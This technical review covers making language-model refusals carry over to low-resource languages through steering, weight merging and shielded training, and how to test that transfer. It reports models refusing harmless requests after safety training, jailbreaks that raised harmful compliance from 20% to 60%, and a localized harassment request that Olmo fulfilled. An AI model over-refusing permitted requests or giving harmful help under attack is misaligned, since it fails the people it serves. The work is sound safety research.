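When the classifier misses a harmful prompt, the system suppresses the direction that might have led the model to refuse anyway. Without target-language examples, Llama's refusals of harmful Khmer prompts fell from 45% to 25%. Developers could avoid this by steering only the prompts the classifier flags, but the model would then keep making the needless refusals it already makes. Either way, they should collect the target-language examples, since 64 prompts are easy to gather.

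The method adds about 1 to 2% to generation time and didn't change accuracy on multilingual MMLU. It needs access to the model's hidden states, so only whoever runs the model can use it. It also doesn't control how the model words its refusal, and Aziz and colleagues didn't test it against jailbreak prompts.

The remaining failures differ between models, which suggests different remedies. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that still got past the system, so a better classifier could fix most of these failures. In Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of such prompts, but the model still didn't refuse after the direction was added, so adjusting the threshold won't help with those. Aziz and colleagues used the same steering strength for every low-resource language, so a higher strength might work for some of them, but the rest would probably need training.

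## Merging an English safety model with a target-language model

Merging combines two finished models by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. A developer who has adapted an open-weight model to Korean or Swahili can use merging to add refusals that another copy learned in English. Both models must start from the same base model, so that a given weight has roughly the same function in each.

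### Language training makes models less safe

Adapting a model to a language can weaken its refusals, even when the training data are ordinary instructions. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 70,000 to 80,000 instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, one language per model. They tested the results on MultiJail with Google's Gemma 3 27B as the judge. (A second judge often gave much lower rates, so all their safety figures here are Gemma's.)

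The share of unsafe answers rose in all eight models. It rose most in Korean, from 38% to 58% for Llama and from 11% to 45% for Qwen3. In Swahili it rose by less than 3 points for both, but more than half of the answers were already unsafe. The Swahili models were also trained with the lowest learning rate, which for Llama was a tenth of the Korean rate, so training probably changed their weights less.

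### Adding and averaging task vectors

Ilharco and colleagues (2023) introduced task vectors, the weight changes that fine-tuning produces. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the vectors for safety and language are

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_0, \qquad v_{\text{lang}} = \theta_{\text{lang}} - \theta_0$$

and task arithmetic adds them back with chosen strengths:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \alpha\, v_{\text{safe}} + \beta\, v_{\text{lang}}$$

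Setting both strengths to 1 applies each change in full. Setting both to 0.5 gives the plain average of the two models. TIES, a more selective method, discards the smallest changes. Where the models moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the change in the dominant direction. Here are the results for an invented model with three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
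| Original | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| English safety model | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Task arithmetic, full strength | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Average | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| TIES | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Averaging halves every change, including those to the first two weights, where the models don't conflict. TIES keeps those two changes at full size but drops the safety model's change to the third weight. DARE, another variant, deletes a random share of each task vector and scales up the rest, so that the two vectors change the same weight less often.

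Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used task arithmetic to give a Chinese model the refusals of an English one. They trained Llama-2-13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added the difference between Meta's chat version of Llama 2 and its pretrained version. This "chat vector" contains everything the chat version learned in fine-tuning, including its refusals. The table gives the share of unsafe answers in percent for three of seven categories, with 200 Chinese prompts in each:

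| Model | Insults | Crime | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 2, trained on Chinese text and instructions | 66.0 | 37.5 | 24.0 |
| The same training, starting from the chat version | 13.0 | 14.5 | 11.5 |
| First model plus the chat vector | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The model in the second row had Meta's safety training before it was trained on Chinese, while the model in the third row was trained on Chinese first and received the safety training afterwards. The third model was safer in all three categories, which suggests that training the chat version on Chinese removed some of its refusals.

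Adding the chat vector can also make a model answer in English. When Huang and colleagues added it to a different Chinese version of Llama, only 21% of the answers to safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector's strength raised this to 99.9%, but unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. Half strength worked well only on a version that had already learned to follow Chinese instructions, and that version gave unsafe answers at most 5% of the time without any vector. A narrower vector might avoid some of these problems. Liang and colleagues describe RESTA, a 2024 method that subtracts a deliberately unaligned model from an aligned one, which should leave out more of what is unrelated to safety.

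Two papers merge models in the same way to add languages. *Merge and Conquer* (2026) combines language-specific base models with general instruction-tuned ones, and reports that a single model can gain several languages. In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) built models for Māori and Chichewa, a language of Malawi, from the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3. They then merged each with Google's instruction-tuned version, weighting the language vector 0.6 and the instruction vector 0.4.

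For the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model, merging raised the score on ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher is better, from 42 to 78, compared with 81 for Google's own version. The Chichewa model started from a version without Google's safety training, so most of its shortfall was not a loss of safety. All the safety tests were in English, so they don't show how the merged model handles harmful requests in Chichewa. Zamir and colleagues consider merging unlikely to guarantee safety across languages.

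### Outer layers from one model, middle layers from the other

Task arithmetic treats every layer the same way, although the first and last layers handle most language-specific processing. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, used this difference between layers to combine maths skills learned in English with ability in other languages. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on English maths problems and another on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, then compared where the weights had changed.

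Language training had mostly changed the attention components in the first and last few layers. Mathematics training had left the first half of the model largely alone. When the researchers reset the first five and last two layers of the maths model to their original values, it did as well as before. Those layers were therefore free to come from the language model:

$$\theta^{(l)}_{\text{merged}} = \begin{cases}\theta^{(l)}_{\text{lang}} & \text{if } l \le b \ \text{ or } \ l > L-u\\[2pt] \theta^{(l)}_{\text{task}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

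Here $l$ is the layer, $L$ is the total number of layers, and $b$ and $u$ are the numbers of layers taken from the bottom and the top. For Llama's 32 layers, values of 3 to 5 for $b$ and 0 to 2 for $u$ worked about equally well. The method can also average a few layers at each boundary, but this made no clear difference.

The merged model should read Swahili with the language model's first layers, solve the problem with the maths model's middle layers, and write the answer with the language model's last layers. These are average accuracies in percent on grade-school maths, over three models of each kind and the nine possible pairs:

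| Language | Original | Language model | Maths model | Average of weights | Layer swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

Swapping helped in Swahili and Telugu, but in Bengali and Japanese the English maths model did better on its own. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that languages with less text benefit most, because skills learned in English already carry over to languages with more text.

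In Swahili, training one model on both datasets together gave 32.1%, almost the same as swapping. The researchers stress that the best swapped model reached 37.2% and the best jointly trained one only 32.8%, but the swapped model was the best of nine pairs, with layer settings chosen for the best result, while the jointly trained model was the best of three. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, a follow-up with four models and three languages, Bandarkar and Peng (2025) found a similarly small advantage for swapping, which gave 21.5% compared with 20.4% for mixed data. They also found that training all the layers and discarding some afterwards was slightly better than freezing those layers from the start, so a developer can swap layers between models that weren't trained for that purpose.

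### Choosing each part by how much it changed

Shin and Hwang adapted layer swapping to safety. Their English safety model is the original Llama or Qwen3 fine-tuned on 2,000 English safety examples. They use the two task vectors to calculate which layers come from which model, rather than fixing this in advance. They make this choice separately for each layer's attention and feed-forward modules in the module-wise version, and for whole layers in the layer-wise version.

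The first step measures how much each kind of training changed module $m$, relative to the size of its original weights. The second divides by the total over all modules, so that each kind of training has shares that add up to 1:

$$n_m = \frac{\|\theta_m - \theta_{0,m}\|}{\|\theta_{0,m}\|}, \qquad p_m = \frac{n_m}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad d_m = p^{\text{safe}}_m - p^{\text{lang}}_m$$

The difference $d_m$ then decides where the module comes from, with a threshold $\tau$ of 0.001:

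$$\theta^{\text{merged}}_m = \begin{cases}\theta^{\text{safe}}_m & \text{if } d_m > \tau\\[2pt] \theta^{\text{lang}}_m & \text{if } d_m < -\tau\\[2pt] \tfrac12\theta^{\text{safe}}_m + \tfrac12\theta^{\text{lang}}_m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the original weights of the attention module in Llama's layer 14 have a length of 50, and that safety training moved them by 0.15 and language training by 0.05. The relative changes are then 0.003 and 0.001. If the relative changes of all 64 modules add up to 0.15 for safety and 0.08 for language, this module's shares are 0.02 and 0.0125. The difference is 0.0075, well above the threshold, so the merged model uses the safety model's version of this module. If the language share were 0.0195, the difference would be only 0.0005, and the merged model would use the average of the two versions.

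Because of the second step, the rule compares where each kind of training concentrated its changes, regardless of their overall size. If language training had moved every module ten times as far, the language share would still be 0.0125 and the choice would be the same. This stops a heavily trained language model from supplying every module. It also means the rule doesn't weigh safety against language ability. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so if some modules have a larger safety share, others must have a larger language share.

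A large change in weights doesn't prove that a module matters, either. Bandarkar and colleagues suspected that the size of the change in an individual weight is too noisy a guide to its importance. Measuring whole modules should reduce the noise, but Shin and Hwang did not test whether the modules they took from the safety model were the ones that produce refusals.

### Safer than the language model, but not than the safety model

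The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on MultiJail. In "fixed swapping", the target-language model supplies the first 8 and last 4 layers for Llama, and the first 4 and last 8 for Qwen3.

| Model | Language | Original | Language model | English safety model | Fixed swapping | Layer-wise | Module-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 37.8 | 57.9 | 11.8 | 23.6 | 12.8 | 15.8 |
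| Llama-3.1-8B | Bengali | 42.8 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 27.3 | 31.2 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Swahili | 55.9 | 58.5 | 33.4 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Telugu | 47.4 | 49.3 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 32.6 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average | 46.0 | 53.9 | 24.2 | 31.5 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Korean | 10.7 | 44.6 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Bengali | 32.0 | 36.8 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 26.3 | 29.7 |
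| Qwen3-8B | Swahili | 72.9 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Telugu | 50.0 | 52.8 | 51.2 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Average | 41.4 | 51.9 | 41.3 | 40.0 | 38.1 | 39.4 |

Merging by layer-wise swapping cut Llama's unsafe rate in Korean from 57.9% to 12.8%, almost as low as the English safety model's. Llama's Swahili rate fell only from 58.5% to 48.8%, and Qwen3's Swahili rate did not improve.

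In Korean, language training had caused much of the unsafe behavior, so restoring layers from the safety model could undo it. In Swahili, however, most of the unsafe answers were already present before language training. The pattern that the selection rule relies on was also less clear in Swahili and Bengali than in Llama's Korean model, where language training had changed the outer layers most and safety training had changed the middle layers most.

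On Llama, the English safety model was safer than every layer-wise and module-wise merge in all four languages, although it was not trained on the target-language data. It averaged 24.2%, compared with 31.4% after merging (lower is safer). On Qwen3, English safety training barely changed the average, and the layer-wise merge scored about 3 points better than the safety model. Under the second judge, the layer-wise merge and the safety model scored almost the same.

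A merged model that is less safe than the safety model is worth having only if it is clearly better at the language. Shin and Hwang tested this with multiple-choice exam questions (MMMLU), reading comprehension (Belebele) and grade-school maths (MGSM). These are the average scores in percent:

| Model | Version | Unsafe answers | Exam | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 46.0 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 51.5 |
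| Llama-3.1-8B | Language model | 53.9 | 35.3 | 56.3 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English safety model | 24.2 | 34.6 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Layer-wise merge | 31.4 | 36.0 | 56.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 41.4 | 38.4 | 70.2 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 51.9 | 38.7 | 70.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | English safety model | 41.3 | 40.7 | 70.3 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer-wise merge | 38.1 | 40.6 | 70.5 | 55.4 |

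(The paper prints 50.1 for the original Llama's reading average, but its four scores average 55.1. The exam average leaves out Telugu.)

For Llama, merging gained 1 to 2 points on each test over the safety model but produced 7 more unsafe answers per hundred, which is a poor trade. There was little to gain from the language models, since Llama's scored lower than the original model on two of the three tests. The tests mainly measure reading and reasoning, so the language models may write better Korean or Telugu than these scores suggest.

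Merging makes more sense when the target-language model has learned a lot. Zamir and colleagues trained their Chichewa models on about 430 million tokens of Chichewa and English before fine-tuning. The merged 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.9% on Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9% for Google's version. For a gain that large, a developer might well accept a somewhat higher rate of unsafe answers than that of an English safety model that can barely use Chichewa.

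### Comparing the merging methods

Much of the apparent success of Shin and Hwang's selection rule comes from Korean. The table repeats the average unsafe rates and adds the Llama average without Korean. "Mixed training" means fine-tuning one model on the language and safety data together.

| Method | Llama, four languages | Llama, without Korean | Qwen3, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training | 38.7 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
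| Task arithmetic | 34.9 | 39.0 | 42.5 |
| TIES | 35.5 | 33.1 | 45.2 |
| DARE | 38.0 | 41.0 | 43.8 |
| Fixed swapping | 31.5 | 34.1 | 40.0 |
| Layer-wise swapping | 31.4 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| Module-wise swapping | 31.4 | 36.6 | 39.4 |

In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, TIES gave the best (lowest) average for Llama, and fixed swapping also beat both automatic versions. On Qwen3, TIES was the worst method. No merging method was reliably best, so a developer should try several, which takes little compute because none requires training.

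The number of layers to swap also matters. In Bengali, taking the first 10 layers of Llama from the language model instead of the first 8 raised the unsafe rate from 27.3% to 34.3%, with no gain in average ability. The automatic rule makes this search unnecessary, but it has its own settings. Shin and Hwang chose the threshold and the equal blend using some of the same tests on which they report results, so those results may slightly overstate how well their method works.

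Mixed training was at a disadvantage in this comparison because safety examples made up less than 3% of its data, whereas merging gives the safety vector much more influence. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, used a larger share of safety data, about 15%. They trained the multilingual model Aya 23 with DPO on safety data, general data or both, in six languages including Hindi and Arabic. They then merged the safety and general models.

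SLERP, which blends two models along an arc instead of a straight line, best balanced safety and general performance. It cut harmful answers by 58% from Aya's starting level, and GPT-4 preferred its general answers to the starting model's 78% of the time. The figures for mixed training were 55% and 71%. The model trained only on safety data was again the safest, cutting harmful answers by 68%, and GPT-4 preferred its general answers 75% of the time. TIES cut harmful answers by 65%, but GPT-4 preferred its general answers only 64% of the time. When the researchers merged models from supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO, TIES reduced harmful answers the least of the four merging methods. These experiments used safety data in all six languages, so they provide little evidence about transfer from English.

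### Safety may merge less cleanly than mathematics

Adding task vectors works best if each one has the same effect with or without the other. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, tested this by predicting the merged model's next-token scores from the two vectors separately:

$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_{a} + \ell_{b} - \ell_{0}$$

Here $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the scores with only one vector added, and $\ell_0$ are the original model's scores. The gap between the merged model's actual predictions and this sum was measured as a share of how far merging had moved the model overall.

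In Qwen2.5-1.5B, safety interfered with programming more than mathematics did, by 6 points on programming prompts and 8 points on general instructions. Before training the later models, Zhu and colleagues predicted that safety would also interfere more than mathematics with English-to-French translation, and it did. Learning to translate isn't quite the same as learning a language, and interference can be harmless, but these results are a reason not to assume that a method that merges mathematics well will also merge refusals well.

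A more specific reason for doubt is that Upadhyaya and Sikdar found safety and language entangled in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Layer swapping takes those layers from the target-language model, which should protect fluency but may discard part of the safety training.

The format of the test prompts can also hide interference. On one set of programming prompts, the extra interference from safety was 6.9 points with plain text, 0.3 points in the template used for fine-tuning, and 12.5 points in a chat template not used for fine-tuning. Developers should therefore test a merged model's refusals with plain prompts and more than one template.

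### Protecting safety during language training

A developer who has not yet adapted the model can try to keep its safety from the start. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, argue that merging afterwards largely fails to restore what language training destroys. Before that training, they score each weight using 500 English examples:

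$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|$$

where $\|X_j\|$ is the overall strength of the input that the weight multiplies. A large weight with a strong input gets a high score. They add up the scores for each input, freeze all the weights attached to the top half of the inputs, and train the rest on raw text in the new language.

They tested this with the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 models and five languages, including Nepali, Hausa and Igbo. Ordinary training lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on English chat and instruction tests by 34%, while training with the frozen weights lowered it by 6%. The frozen version also kept more of its English safety than any other adaptation method they compared, and it learned the new languages about as well as a fully trained model. They did not measure safety in those languages.

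Replaying old examples during training is another option. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several ways of preserving refusals while fine-tuning three models on mathematics, sentiment classification or programming. DER, which mixes in stored examples and trains the model to keep its earlier outputs on them, worked best, ahead of the merging methods they tried. None of the tasks involved learning a new language, however.

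## Testing whether safety has transferred

A falling attack success rate is the usual evidence that a method works, but a model can also lower it by refusing everything or by writing nonsense. To find out whether safety has transferred, testers should give the trained model and an untrained copy the same prompts, of four kinds:

1. Harmful requests in English, in each target language and in several held-out languages.
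2. Harmful requests on topics that the training data did not cover.
3. Harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, in all the same languages.
4. Requests about local harms, written by speakers of each language.

For each language, researchers should report the shares of answers that are safe, unsafe and invalid, the share written in the right language, and the share of harmless requests refused.

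### Similar behavior in every language can still be bad

Besides the variance of the safety rates, which compares whole languages, Bu and colleagues measure pairwise agreement (PAG), which compares the answers to a single request $q$:

$$\text{PAG}(q) = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i(q)=a_j(q)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the number of languages, and $a_i(q)$ labels the answer in language $i$ as safe or unsafe. Ten languages form 45 pairs. If nine answers are safe and one is unsafe, 36 pairs agree and the score is 0.8. The lowest possible score is 0.44, when five answers are safe and five are unsafe, so the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's average of 0.50 is close to the minimum.

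Measuring agreement between languages on each request can reveal differences that the variance in their safety rates does not show. A model might respond safely to 90% of requests in each of two languages but fail on entirely different requests. The variance would be zero, but the safety labels would agree on only 80% of requests.

Neither measure shows whether the model is safe or useful, as three invented models illustrate:

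| Model | Attack success rate | Variance | Agreement | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses only harmful requests | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Complies with everything | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0% |

Safety rates also became more even across languages, but lower on average, when Bu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with SDRRL, which fine-tunes a model on translations of its own English answers. The standard deviation across languages fell from 26 points to 11, while the average rate fell from 82% to 72% and the English rate from 96% to 51%.

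The safety rates also limit how high the agreement can be, because two languages whose rates differ by 3 percentage points must disagree on at least 3% of requests. For Gemma-2 with MLC, the ten published rates limit average agreement to about 0.985 at most, so the published figure of 0.999 is slightly too high.

### Harmless requests in every language

The best harmless test prompts differ from harmful ones only in the words that make the request harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues built such pairs for MSafeTemp, a dataset released in October 2026 that covers 60 languages. They replaced the harmful words in each request with labelled blanks, translated the remaining text, and filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless words. They measured needless refusals only on requests that a model can safely answer in full.

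They also fine-tuned several models on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, followed by DPO. The table shows what this did to two models, in percent before and after training:

| Model | Complied with harmful Swahili requests | Refused harmless Swahili requests | Refused harmless English requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 → 2.6 | 5.8 → 5.6 | 6.4 → 5.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.3 → 1.0 | 0.3 → 45.1 | 10.3 → 10.1 |

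Attack success rate, by which Olmo looks like the greater success, doesn't measure refusals of harmless requests. After training, Olmo refused almost half of the harmless Swahili requests, which an English test would not have revealed. The figures for single languages are rough because some are based on fewer than 30 usable answers, but Olmo's average refusal rate across all the languages also rose, from 2.7% to 19.8%.

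Test sets of harmless prompts need checking too. Human reviewers disputed many of MSafeTemp's harmless labels, often because a softened version still sounded harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues had a model check OR-Bench, a widely used English test of needless refusals, and it classed about 20% of the prompts as harmful. The ideal refusal rate on such a test is therefore above zero. Testers also have to decide whether a partial or hedged answer counts as a refusal. In a check on Llama and Apertus, a Swiss open model, most of the extra refusals after fine-tuning disappeared when only full refusals counted.

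### Which languages and topics to hold out

A held-out language may be an easy test of transfer because the model saw a lot of it in pretraining, or because it is closely related to a language in the training set. Italian is an easy test for most models, so safe answers in Italian are weak evidence of safety in Zulu.

MSafeTemp's 16 held-out languages make it possible to compare these cases. These are attack success rates in percent, before and after the training just described:

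| Held-out language | Related languages in training | Apertus-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | Spanish, French | 16.6 → 1.0 | 12.3 → 1.1 |
| Bosnian | Croatian, Serbian | 10.1 → 0.9 | 20.1 → 1.7 |
| Basque | None | 13.7 → 1.7 | 29.2 → 1.5 |
| Georgian | None | 13.7 → 1.3 | 21.3 → 2.2 |
| Hausa | Arabic, Amharic (distant) | 11.1 → 6.9 | 8.7 → 3.6 |
| Zulu | Swahili | 12.4 → 9.7 | 26.9 → 6.4 |

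Basque and Georgian have no relatives in the training set, but both models became about as safe in them as in Catalan. Zulu has a relative in the set, Swahili, but still had the highest rates of unsafe answers after training. A model's proficiency in a language may therefore matter more than whether the training included a related language, although the study did not measure this. The study also trained the models on answers in dozens of languages, so safety may transfer differently with methods that anchor three or four languages to English.

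For each held-out language, testers should list its closest relative among the training languages, the model's scores for reading and writing it, and the amount of pretraining text in that language, if available. Testers can find that amount for fully open models such as Olmo, whose developers publish the training data.

Compliance varies about as much by topic as by language. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with 19% of translated requests about crime and 3% of those for explicit content. Its compliance rate ranged from 4% in Amharic to 19% in Swahili. A model trained on many fraud prompts might learn to refuse fraud requests in every language but still help with weapons.

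Neuwinger and colleagues took their training and test requests from different sources, which comes close to testing new topics. Chemical and biological misuse makes up 11% of their main test set but is rare in the training source. Llama's average attack success rate fell from 15.9% to 2.0% on the main test set, and from 10.5% to 0.8% on unused requests from the training source. Safety therefore carried over to a different mix of topics almost as well as it did to new requests from the training source.

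Keeping every version of a request on the same side of the train-test split is just as important. If the English version is in the training data and the Swahili version is in the test set, the model has already learned to refuse that request, and the test will overstate transfer. MSafeTemp keeps all translations and paraphrases of a request together.

### How much could be chance?

For a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

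$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

MultiJail has 315 prompts per language, so a measured rate of 3% unsafe answers has a margin of error of 1.9 points, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Even zero unsafe answers is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. This makes many published rankings uncertain. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the Swahili attack success rate was 4.1% with on-policy self-distillation and 6.0% with off-policy, a difference of six prompts that could easily be chance.

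Averaging over languages helps less than the larger number of answers suggests, because translations of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two translations, the margin for an average over $m$ languages is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}$$

With ten languages and a rate of 3%, the margin of error is 0.6 points if the translations are independent and 1.1 points if $\rho$ is 0.3. Neuwinger and colleagues account for correlation between translations by resampling whole requests with all their translations. For Llama-3.3-70B, this gave a range of 8.5% to 18.0% for the original English requests, of which there are only 200, and 4.5% to 6.1% for the translations.

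Comparisons between two models are more precise if testers look at which answers changed. Suppose training reduces the number of unsafe answers from 40 to 30. If 12 unsafe answers became safe and 2 safe answers became unsafe, the improvement is probably real. If 30 became safe and 20 became unsafe, the same net change could well be chance. Neither calculation accounts for the randomness of training itself, which testers can only measure by training the model several times.

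Test results also depend on the number of attempts per request. Neuwinger and colleagues put each of 200 harmful requests inside ten different jailbreak prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 20% of the requests with the first jailbreak, but to 60% with at least one of the ten. A test with one attempt per request measures the model's usual behavior but underestimates how often a determined attacker will succeed.

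### Judges disagree by more than most methods improve

Language models do nearly all the scoring in this field, and the choice of judge can change the measured unsafe rate more than training does. When Shin and Hwang had two models judge one Llama model's answers to MultiJail's Swahili prompts, one judge rated 55.9% of the answers unsafe and the other rated 14.7% unsafe.

Neuwinger and colleagues compared their main judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, with two models from Meta on a sample of 5,000 responses. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

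$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. On harmless prompts, the main judge and Llama-3.3-70B had a kappa of 0.90. On harmful prompts, the main judge and Llama Guard 4 gave the same label 71% of the time, but chance alone would produce about half of those matches or more, so kappa was only 0.40. It was 0.53 in English and 0.31 in low-resource languages, so judges are least reliable where researchers most need them.

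Most of the disagreement came from answers that were partly compliant or had both harmful and legitimate uses, which the main judge labeled unsafe. Safety training improved the scores from all three judges, but the gap between languages varied by judge. For the untrained Apertus-8B, the attack success rate was 4.1 points higher in translation than in English according to the main judge, but 1.6 points lower according to Llama Guard. Neuwinger and colleagues consider the Llama Guard estimate too noisy to settle the question.

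Human checks help only if the reviewers can read the answers. Qin and colleagues had five people label 1,956 responses, and their majority label matched GPT-4o's more than 97% of the time. The reviewers agreed with one another least on invalid responses, about 90% of the time. They were reading English machine translations, so the check is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o recognizes invalid answers in the original language.

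### A model that is 4% safe on one test and 99.7% safe on another

In Swahili, the Qwen2.5-7B that Bu and colleagues trained with MPO was safe on only 4.4% of their PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, yet its attack success rate on MultiJail was only 0.3%. These results seem contradictory because the two tests treat invalid answers differently. GPT-4o judged both, but the paper's appendices show that its instructions were different for each. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, its score also rewards answers for following the user's instructions and offering helpful information. A string of meaningless Swahili does neither, so it is likely to score badly even though it can't hurt anyone. On MultiJail, the judge can call the same string invalid.

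Bu and colleagues don't state whether invalid answers count towards the attack success rate. If the MultiJail figure counted them, the model would have given 314 sensible and safe answers out of 315 on that test while failing 172 times out of 180 on the other. It is much more likely that the figure leaves them out.

Both ways of counting nonsense answers are defensible. A developer worried about misuse may not mind them, since they don't help an attacker, but one who wants the model to serve Swahili speakers should treat them as failures. Publishing the three shares separately lets readers choose how to count, and shows whether training replaced harmful answers with refusals or with nonsense, as Qwen3-8B's results in Swahili illustrate.

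### Reruns of MPO and SDRRL

Three teams have trained Qwen2.5-7B with MPO and tested it on MultiJail, with very different results:

| Team | Languages in training | Languages in the average | Invalid answers | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | English and 6 others | 6 | Count as failures | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Qin and colleagues | English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali | 10 | Count as failures | 20.3% | 14.9% |
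| Bu and colleagues | English and 9 others | 10 | Apparently left out | 12.7% | 3.9% |

The relative reduction ranges from about a fifth to more than two thirds. Much of the difference comes from Swahili, where the rate fell from 98% to 92% in Zhao and colleagues' test and from 31% to 0.3% in Bu and colleagues'. As the previous example shows, the drop to 0.3% is probably not a real success.

The training pairs also differed. Zhao and colleagues had each model write its own refusals, Qin and colleagues used answers from GPT-4o, and Bu and colleagues used answers that another model, Alpaca3-8B, had written for PKU-SafeRLHF. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's English safety rate fell from 93% to 81%, although MPO includes a term meant to preserve English. They acknowledge that differences in data quality may have made some older methods look worse than in the original papers.

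Neuwinger and colleagues also tested the MPO-trained Llama-3.1-8B that Zhao and colleagues had released, which rules out mistakes in retraining. They used MultiJail with their own judge, which counts only harmful help as a failure. The average failure rate across nine languages other than English was 3.3% for the original Llama and 3.9% after MPO, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues had reported a fall from 31.9% to 6.0%. Their test also counted unrelated answers as failures, but that can't be the only reason for the gap. Even in English, where unrelated answers should be rare, the original Llama's failure rate was 14.6% on their test and 1.6% on Neuwinger and colleagues'. MPO therefore fixed a serious problem only by the stricter standard, since the original Llama's failure rate was already low by the more lenient one.

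On the same test, a Llama model trained on RefusEU, the European dataset, averaged 0.0%, so some improvement was possible. But without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests, we can't rule out that it also scored zero by refusing too much.

The results for SDRRL conflict. Qin and colleagues found that it lowered the average attack success rate on MultiJail from 21.7% to 14.2% for Qwen3-8B, with a similar fall for Llama-3-8B. Bu and colleagues found no change for Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemma-2-9B, they found that the rate rose from 4.4% to 20.2% in five training languages and from 4.1% to 28.9% in five others.

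Gemma's rate of unsafe answers in English rose from 1% to 34%. Before this training, Gemma answered harmful English prompts safely, so training on its own English answers should not have taught it to comply. The training more likely damaged the model in general, since accuracy on the English MMLU exam fell from 74% to 52% for Gemma and from 76% to 32% for Qwen. Bu and colleagues updated all the weights and apparently used over 100 times as much data as for English-only DPO. They also translated the answers with NLLB, while Qin and colleagues used GPT-4o. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which one caused the damage.

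Both teams used SDRRL and MPO as baselines for their own methods, so they had less reason to tune these older methods carefully. Comparisons are more convincing when a team tests another team's released model, or when two methods share the same data, judge and amount of tuning.

### Harms that English data do not cover

Most multilingual test sets consist of requests translated from English, so they contain the names, laws and insults of English speakers. To make translated requests more local, Neuwinger and colleagues had a language model write a "cultural card" for nearly every language in MSafeTemp, listing local groups, events, institutions and sensitive subjects. A judge model then selected the entries that fit the blanks in a translated request.

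One request is for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. In the ordinary German version, the message urges football fans to harass a referee. In the localized version, it urges the Identitarian Movement, a real far-right group, to harass "passport Germans", a far-right insult for naturalized citizens. Olmo-3-7B refused all five ordinary versions but wrote the message for the localized one.

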